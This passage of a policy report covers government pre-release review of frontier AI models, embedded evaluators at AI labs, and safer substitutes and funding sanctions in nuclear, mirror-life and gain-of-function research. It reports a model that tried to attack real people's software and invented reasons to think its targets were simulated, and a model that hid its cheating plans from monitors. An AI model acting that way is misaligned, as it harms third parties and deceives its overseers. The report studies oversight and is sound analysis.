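OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models to selected US-based organisations, whose overseas employees could also use them. Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the list. Raj describes the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their identities with the authorities. Chief executive Sam Altman seemed to think officials had a say. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of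 the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

OpenAI also objected in its announcement. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI said it had accepted the limit as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

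OpenAI had good reason to think that a refusal might bring an order, because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government later lifted the restriction in return for commitments from the company. An order could have cost OpenAI far more than a few weeks of sales. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to fight the government.

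### Voluntary review, or licensing without published rules

Critics who favour light regulation argued that the government was now deciding who could use new models but had published no standard for doing so. The National quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, who asked what factors officials were using. He added that people who develop and use AI have constitutional rights to share and receive information. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI plan, said that policy had gone from "implausibly libertarian" to "increasingly draconian and opaque" within weeks.

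Supporters of regulation made a similar complaint. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants binding federal standards for the largest developers. It would also let senior officials halt dangerous work in an emergency. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court for an extension, which would require substantial evidence of severe harm.

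The White House is right that the order creates no licensing requirement and that a company can lawfully ignore it. In practice, though, as the critics say, an informal request from an agency with severe powers carries an implied threat, and the action against Anthropic had made that threat believable. The theory of responsive regulation depends on such a threat, so the pressure on OpenAI is not in itself a fault.

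The lack of stated terms is a more serious problem. OpenAI told its customers roughly when to expect a wider release, but not what government finding would allow or prevent it. Without stated conditions, a developer cannot know which safeguards to build, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are responding to danger or to politics. Some people suspected politics in Anthropic's case, because the company had recently refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Courts can review a formal order, but they have little to review when a company agrees to a request.

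### Evaluators inside the companies

The summer's break-ins made outside testing before release look inadequate. On September 12, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators within Anthropic. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

The White House then obtained a broader promise on September 29, when executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"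 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

Anthropic brought in METR in October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model design remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

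These terms came out of bargaining. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared trade secrets would leak. This fear is reasonable, since an evaluator may work with several rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes one safeguard, which bars the embedded team from sharing its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, still needs approval to publish.

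OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has its own narrow task.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
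| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and the company's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

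The two companies differ most in how freely assessors can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages employees to treat the METR team as colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with people the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

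Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check, but no document records this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company considerable control over the evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

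The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, all closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, said the terms would make it easy to hide problems. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, reportedly over information they shared while working with outsiders, which may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

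OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run that it is studying. Even so, the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI has itself acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

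Evaluators need time as much as permission. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team that stays for months can follow up on what it does not understand, which is the best argument for embedding evaluators.

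Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the practice of placing government examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners report to a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank does not choose them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators. METR's position at Anthropic gives it a good chance of finding a serious problem and telling the public, but no power to make the company act.

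### Where cooperation breaks down

A developer can stop giving access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first submitting it to the UK's AISI, although it had given similar US organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist trend.

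Anthropic did not explain its decision to ITPro. One possible source of friction was an AISI evaluation in July, during which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. But there is no direct evidence that this episode is why AISI lost its access.

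A better-supported explanation emerged three weeks later, after Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. An unnamed US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either US testers had finished with Astra first or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed. AISI's access depends on the companies' goodwill, and an informal request from Washington was apparently enough to suspend it.

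Developers can also change their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic's first safety framework sorted models into numbered safety levels, and the company promised to define level 4 before its models reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the framework then in force set out broad capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed tests the company had promised, which would warn that a model was approaching them. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old commitment. It had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document that few people would read.

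In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important commitment, to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and agreements between rivals to pause together are one attempt to solve it. Anthropic postponed a training run that November, so it was still willing to pause, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so. The written commitment was valuable mainly because it gave them that assurance.

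The most basic weakness of voluntary testing is that a bad result may have no consequence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not verify the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do. Under ARI's blueprint, if a developer and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would stop until they settled the dispute.

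## Offering a safer way to reach the same goal

A laboratory asked to pause research or limit a release has to give something up. Outsiders can make this easier by offering a safer way to get what the laboratory wants. In the decision rule, such a substitute raises V, the value of stopping, so it only has to cover the difference between the value of the research and the expected sanction.

### What makes a substitute acceptable

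A substitute has to serve the laboratory's goal, which may have little to do with the part of the research that worries outsiders. A physicist who runs a research reactor wants neutrons, and usually doesn't care whether the fuel could also make a bomb. The substitute also has to be ready in time, because a promising idea is little help to a laboratory whose grant ends next year or whose rival is about to publish.

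Someone has to pay for the safer method and for the switch to it. Most of the benefit of safer research goes to people outside the laboratory, so the laboratory has little reason to pay for the change alone. The scientists also need to keep their careers and standing. A virologist who has spent twenty years learning to handle dangerous viruses gains nothing if the money for safer research goes to a computer modeller.

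### Research reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons for physics experiments, materials testing and making medical isotopes. Many used to run on highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some used fuel enriched to about 90%, the level weapons designers prefer. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235 and is impractical for weapons.

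Conversion leaves most of the reactor as it was, but the new fuel is hard to make. An operator who replaces 93% enriched uranium with 19.75% needs about 4.7 times as much uranium to get the same amount of uranium-235, and it has to fit into the same space. The added uranium-238 also absorbs neutrons. Engineers therefore had to develop denser fuels, test them under irradiation and show regulators that each converted reactor would be safe. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, now runs the programme. NNSA's *Research Reactor Conversion* lists the agency's services to operators, including feasibility studies, safety analyses and help with buying the replacement fuel.

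The Energy Policy Act of 1992 added pressure to the offer. It allowed the export of highly enriched uranium for a research reactor only if no suitable low-enriched fuel existed, the operator promised to switch once one did, and the United States was actively developing one. An operator who made the promise could keep the reactor running in the meantime and did not have to switch to a fuel that didn't work. The promise was also easier to make because the United States had to help by developing the fuel.

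NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* counts 104 research reactors and five medical isotope facilities that have converted or shut down. A reactor at Kyoto University later brought the total to 111, according to NNSA. These totals overstate what the offer achieved, because a reactor that closed did not accept a substitute and may have been due to close anyway. An earlier count in Physics Today listed 68 reactors and one isotope facility that had converted, and 26 reactors that had shut down. Even those 69 conversions are good evidence that laboratories will accept a substitute that lets them continue the same work.

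But conversion was slow. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) cites a 2014 government budget document that lists 88 of 200 reactors as converted or closed, 36 years after the programme began. The Kyoto project alone began in the late 2000s and took more than a decade, according to NNSA. Many of the remaining reactors have unusual designs and need performance that no approved low-enriched fuel can provide. By January 2026, American and Kazakh engineers had made experimental fuel blocks for one of these reactors but were still planning the next steps, according to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

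Companies that make medical isotopes resisted the 1992 law more successfully than the reactor operators. Their main product is molybdenum-99, which hospitals need for millions of scans a year. They made it by irradiating small targets of highly enriched uranium. To switch to low-enriched uranium, they needed new targets, new chemical processing and new approval from drug regulators, all for a product with low profits. They could also warn that patients would suffer if supplies failed. In 2005 Congress exempted exports for producers in Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands from the 1992 conditions.

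The exemption removed the pressure while the substitute was still unattractive. In 2012 Congress restored the pressure and improved the offer with a law that set a date for ending the exports, allowed a delay if supplies ran short, and gave financial help to American producers that avoided highly enriched uranium. The export ban took effect in January 2022, after officials certified that the world had enough molybdenum-99 from other sources. The isotope makers could meet the goal, but they needed a deadline and more help with the cost than the reactor operators had.

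### Former Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost most of their income. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to hostile states. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The center paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked.

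This met most of the conditions well. The scientists mainly needed an income and wanted to continue doing science, and the centre provided both. They could keep their jobs and colleagues, publish their results and work with foreign partners. One weakness was that paying scientists at a weapons institute could also help keep the institute going.

The best-known evidence on such programmes is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Ball and Gerber concluded that the assistance worked, but that there was still a danger of scientists leaving.

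However, a survey of intentions cannot show how many scientists would go. A fifth of the sample is about 120 people, and considering a job abroad is much easier than finding an employer, leaving one's family and getting past the security services. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. On that account, most of those who needed money found it without spreading weapons. The survey could also have missed dangerous people, because anyone already negotiating with a foreign government had good reason to lie.

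The survey also cannot establish that grants caused the difference. Foreign partners probably preferred scientists with good reputations and international contacts, who had better prospects at home and may have been less tempted to leave even without a grant. Separating the effect of the money from the effect of selection would have required assigning grants by lottery or following the same people before and after they received one. The survey covered only scientists, but technicians, retired staff and administrators knew useful secrets too, and the grants were less likely to reach them.

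The arrangement depended on the Russian government as well as the scientists. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* linked Russia's plan to withdraw from the centre to the declining political influence of Russian scientists. Russia left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. Even after years of offering scientists a good substitute, a foreign funder can lose access to them if their government no longer wants the arrangement.

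### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids and its DNA of right-handed nucleotides. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Chemists became interested in them because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made from these molecules could last longer, and mirror bacteria might be a convenient way to manufacture them.

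In 2019, the US National Science Foundation made two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale. The grants' stated aim was to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, *Mirror Life*, 2025). Chinese and European public funders also supported work with similar aims (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026).

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, states that the group included researchers who had held creating them as a long-term goal. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell, according to GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering. Researchers at both universities that had received the 2019 grants also signed.

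Most of the group doubted that the danger was serious until they studied how living things defend themselves. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. The group considered whether engineers could make mirror bacteria safe by making them depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature. They rejected this because the bacteria might evolve to live without the nutrient, and because anyone who obtained them could remove the dependence fairly easily.

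The signatories gave up the goal of making any mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards. They also wanted to prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, from which someone else could assemble a cell. They asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror proteins and nucleic acids, which have uses in drugs and research. Most research on non-mirror synthetic cells could also continue, as could studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

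This substitution was close to ideal. The useful goal was the molecules, and chemists could already make many of them without a living cell, while mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Making the molecules chemically was also much cheaper. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Most of the researchers could stay in the same field and use the same skills.

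We can learn little from this case about laboratories that are close to success. Nobody had a half-finished mirror bacterium to abandon, and no company's income depended on one. The researchers also persuaded themselves, and people usually find it easier to act on their own analysis than on a demand from outside. Some colleagues thought the goal was unachievable anyway. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image systems, told Chemistry World for *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* that he supported caution but did not expect anyone to synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

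Funders then began to act on the warning. Several US funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they funded should avoid enabling it. Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The prohibition does not cover most purely computational work, and the policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would need further legislation.

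By early 2026 researchers had scaled back or abandoned the earlier mirror-cell projects, and those who wrote the warning did not believe anyone was actively trying to make mirror bacteria, Ireland reported. There was still no global moratorium, although UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended one. Specialists met in Singapore on September 28 to discuss next steps, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. In a strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the research organisation RAND expects that some scientists may try to create mirror life anyway, because they reject the concerns or think they can control the risks. RAND recommends that the United States work with China on collective restraint.

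The signatories' reasoning about the danger is still partly untested. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune defences is less certain. British scientific advisers have pointed out that mirror molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that laboratories could test the immunity question without making a mirror organism. The results could strengthen the case for stopping or give researchers a reason to resume.

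The hardest disagreement concerns the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version could produce mirror proteins outside a cell much more easily than chemical synthesis can. This would make the safe alternative more useful but also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror bacterium. Fady is against making a mirror ribosome, but said he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living organism or synthetic cell. That condition would be difficult to enforce once many laboratories had the method, so any agreement to accept a substitute has to define how far researchers may improve it.

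### Gain-of-function experiments

Critics of the 2011 bird flu experiments also offered alternatives, but the virologists did not accept them as replacements. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, first estimated the danger of continuing such experiments. High-security laboratories in the United States had about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. Lipsitch and Galvani cited estimates of 5% to 60% for the chance that an accidental influenza infection would start an outbreak.

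They then proposed research that would not need a new pandemic virus. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a later assessment for the US government's biosecurity advisers, examined the risks of such alternatives.

| Safer approach | Danger of infection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing virus sequences and modelling proteins on a computer | None, although someone could misuse the findings | Whether a predicted change works in a real virus |
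| Testing single viral proteins | None, because there is no complete virus | How the proteins work together |
| Using weakened strains | Varies with the strain, and can be very low | Whether the dangerous strain behaves in the same way |
| Studying how seasonal flu adapted to people | Lower, because many people already have some immunity | How H5N1 would adapt |
| Developing universal vaccines and new antiviral drugs | No need to create a more transmissible virus | Which mutations allow a virus to spread |

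Fouchier and Kawaoka, who led the two bird flu projects, replied in CIDRAP's *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies*. Fouchier called the proposed research important and said much of it was already under way, but argued that only experiments with infectious viruses could prove how a virus adapts to mammals. Kawaoka warned that results from seasonal flu could be misleading, since H5N1 multiplies faster and infects different cells and organs. Fouchier also disputed the accident estimate, which was based on only 11 infections, none of which involved a virus or spread to another person.

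Lipsitch and Galvani accepted part of this. They had already written in their paper that a full understanding of transmission would eventually require intact viruses. In *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), they then conceded that the alternatives might not answer exactly the same question. They argued that this did not matter, because the purpose of risking lives was to save more lives, and understanding transmission was only one way to do that. A universal vaccine could protect people even if nobody learned which mutations let H5N1 spread.

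The two sides also disagreed about how much the original experiments had contributed. Kawaoka said they had shown that H5N1 could cause a pandemic and that governments should keep their vaccine stockpiles. Lipsitch and Galvani replied that the United States had already stockpiled tens of millions of doses. They pointed out that a mutation can affect strains differently. When other researchers put mutations from the laboratory viruses into more recent bird viruses, those viruses lacked the expected ability to bind to human cells. A list of dangerous mutations is therefore an unreliable guide to which wild virus will spread next. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, judged that the expected benefits had yet to appear.

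In 2017 the US health department adopted a funding test that favoured the virologists. Reviewers had to ask whether a safer method could address "the same question" equally well. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objected that changing the method nearly always changes the question slightly, so almost any experiment could pass. He wanted reviewers to ask instead whether another experiment would serve the same goal. Casagrande's study had found gain-of-function research uniquely useful for only nine of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza, and for three of 13 in research on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

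Evans used an invented example to show why a slightly less useful alternative can be better. Suppose a risky experiment has a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. On average, it saves a net 8.9 million lives. An alternative has the same chances of success and disaster, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and an accident would kill 10 million. On average, the alternative saves a net 8.909 million lives, 9,000 more than the original experiment.

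But alternatives could not replace all gain-of-function work. Casagrande judged such work essential for growing enough vaccine virus, for testing whether viruses can escape new drugs, and for giving laboratory animals a coronavirus disease that resembles the human one. The US government paused gain-of-function grants in 2014 but soon resumed funding for MERS studies of this last kind. It makes sense to judge each experiment by its purpose, and to be strictest about those that make bird flu easier to transmit, because Casagrande found this was the only change to bird flu viruses that significantly increased the risk of a pandemic.

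Fouchier and Kawaoka were right that the alternatives could not directly show whether H5N1 can become airborne in mammals, but Lipsitch and Galvani were also right that public health does not depend entirely on the answer. The offer failed largely because the two sides had not agreed on the goal, whereas in the reactor programme everyone accepted that the operators wanted neutrons. Much of the proposed money would also have gone to other specialists, such as vaccine developers and computer modellers. Lipsitch and Galvani explicitly wanted funders to shift resources away from the virologists' experiments, so to Fouchier and Kawaoka the substitute looked much like a funding cut.

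### Alternatives for frontier AI developers

Narrow scientific models are the best-known safer alternative to general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. The company has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Such a model can speed up drug research without being able to write software, persuade people or break into computers.

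AlphaFold shows that narrow AI can bring a company scientific results and prestige, but Google DeepMind also developed its general-purpose Gemini models. A narrow model cannot do the office work and programming that customers pay frontier developers for. It may also be unsafe, because a model that designs useful proteins may help to design harmful ones. The 2026 US policy on life sciences leaves most computational biology unrestricted, but directs the White House science office to convene officials from several agencies to monitor its combination with AI.

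Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a more ambitious alternative. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system would not be an agent, meaning it would not plan and take actions of its own.

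Bengio and colleagues suggested that Scientist AI could help human researchers and also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. For example, if an AI agent tried to run a command on a company's computers, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause serious harm, and the company's software would block it if the estimate was above a set limit. The method depends on good estimates, which are hardest to make for unfamiliar kinds of harm. A user could also get around the restriction on agency by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal and having another program carry out each answer. As with the mirror ribosome, improving the substitute would also make the dangerous version easier to build.

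Scientist AI meets the condition about careers best, because AI researchers could work on it with the skills they already have. Bengio turned from general AI research to safety in 2023. Scientist AI does worse on the other conditions. Developers sell agents because customers want software that completes tasks, and a system that only answers questions would replace only part of that business. Agents also already exist. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, started in 2025 with about $30 million, a tiny sum for a frontier developer.

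Governments, foundations and developers also pay for safety research, which is valuable but rarely replaces the work that causes concern. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both team leaders resigned, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI continued to develop more capable models throughout. Some safety research also needs access to the newest models, which gives developers an argument for building them. Successful research may also allow a developer to go further than it otherwise would have.

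No frontier developer appears to have given up a line of research for any of these alternatives. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 delayed training but did not replace it. Individual researchers have changed direction, as the mirror-life scientists did, but a company can hire others to continue their work. The general ability to plan and act makes frontier models both dangerous and profitable. Replacing agents with Scientist AI would therefore leave a developer with a different business, whereas a reactor operator could replace the dangerous fuel and still have a reactor.

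An offer might work better if it covered all the leading developers at once. A joint pause would lower G for each of them, so a smaller reward would be enough. The reward could be computing power for safety research or guaranteed government purchases of narrow scientific models. Nobody has made frontier developers such an offer on a scale that would test this.

Replacing a single dangerous method is more realistic than replacing a whole line of research. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat learned to hide its plans and often continued to cheat. They recommended that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning, so that it remains useful for monitoring. A developer that follows this advice gives up one training method but keeps its products, its staff and most of its performance, much like a reactor operator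 who changes the fuel. Developers will accept the substitute only as long as models with readable reasoning can compete with models without it.

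## Withholding money: grant conditions, pauses, bans and lost contracts

The virologists who turned down safer methods still depended on public grants. A funder can put pressure on such researchers simply by refusing to pay for an experiment, even if no law forbids it. Once it has awarded a grant, however, it has to follow a procedure to take the money back.

### From a grant condition to debarment

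US agencies follow common grant rules, which the White House budget office revised in 2024. An agency can attach conditions to a grant, demand records, suspend payments or terminate the grant. It can also exclude an organisation or person from nearly all new grants and contracts across the federal government, either temporarily (suspension) or for a set period (debarment).

| Step | What the agency must show | How the laboratory can reply |
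|---|---|---|
| Added condition | A specific risk, such as a poor record or a breach of earlier terms | It can ask the agency to reconsider |
| Request for records | That the records relate to the grant | It can dispute their relevance, but has no right to a hearing |
| Suspension or termination of the grant | A breach of its terms or, where the terms allow it, that the grant no longer serves the agency's priorities | It can object and submit evidence; some agencies also hear appeals |
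| Government-wide suspension | Adequate evidence of a serious cause, such as a wilful breach, and a need to act at once | It has 30 days to contest the suspension, which is already in force |
| Debarment | That a serious cause more likely than not exists | It has 30 days to reply before the decision, and can later ask for a shorter ban |

An agency that adds conditions to a grant must tell the laboratory how to have them removed. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years, although officials can set a longer period.

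A laboratory can sue if it thinks an agency has broken the rules, but a remedy may take a long time. In June 2025 a judge ordered the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to restore grants it had terminated. NIH restored more than 2,000, according to Granted AI, a commercial site for grant applicants. The Supreme Court then indicated, in a 5–4 preliminary ruling, that such cases belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award compensation but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project, so a laboratory might win its case long after its staff have left.

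### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (The Scientist, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). It asked researchers who already had money for such work to pause voluntarily while its advisers assessed the risks. An agency could exempt a project it considered urgently necessary for public health or national security.

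The pause initially stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals individually, using the funding test that favoured the virologists. By early 2019 the health department's reviewers had approved experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The pause delayed the best-known bird flu research by about four years without ending it.

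It is unclear how many of the other groups found money elsewhere. Those that did had little obligation to tell anyone, because federal policy on risky biology generally did not cover privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes a partial exception for federally listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, whose possession and use the government regulates regardless of who funds the work.

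### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, used an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2016, during the pause, EcoHealth reported that its Chinese partners had already combined parts of different SARS-like viruses, and it proposed testing how well the new viruses caused infection. NIH staff referred the plan to a committee, which cleared it, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

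As a condition of the grant, NIH required EcoHealth to stop and inform the agency if one of the new viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2018, mice carrying a human receptor became sicker with one of the combined viruses than with the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, but EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in that year's progress report.

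NIH then took the steps out of order. It terminated the grant in April 2020, and the health department's inspector general later found that it had not followed the proper procedure. In July 2020 NIH reinstated the grant but immediately suspended it, with a list of demands about the Wuhan institute. In 2021 it asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks, which the institute never provided, and in 2022 it ended the institute's part of the grant. The health department suspended the institute from federal funding in July 2023 and debarred it for ten years that September. It suspended EcoHealth and its president, Peter Daszak, in May 2024 and debarred both for five years in January 2025.

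These debarments had different effects. The institute had received about $600,000 from the grant over five years, but its main funder is the Chinese state. By 2023 it had received no NIH money for three years, so debarment gave it little reason to hand over the notebooks. Its researchers continued to publish on bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth received most of its income from the US government, so a five-year exclusion threatened its survival.

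### The May 2025 order

President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, raised the financial penalties for breaking the rules on gain-of-function research. It requires agencies to add new terms to every life-science grant and contract. A recipient that violates the order or related regulations can immediately lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a violation by one researcher as a violation by the whole university.

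Another term makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. This invokes the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Neither the order nor the policy that followed it creates a separate hearing for accused institutions, so they would have to rely on the general rules.

NIH acted quickly on the order's demand to stop current work. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) announced in June that NIH would terminate funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. NIH gave institutions until June 30 to check their own research for projects it had missed. It also refused to consider exceptions, though nearly half the projects under the earlier pause had obtained them.

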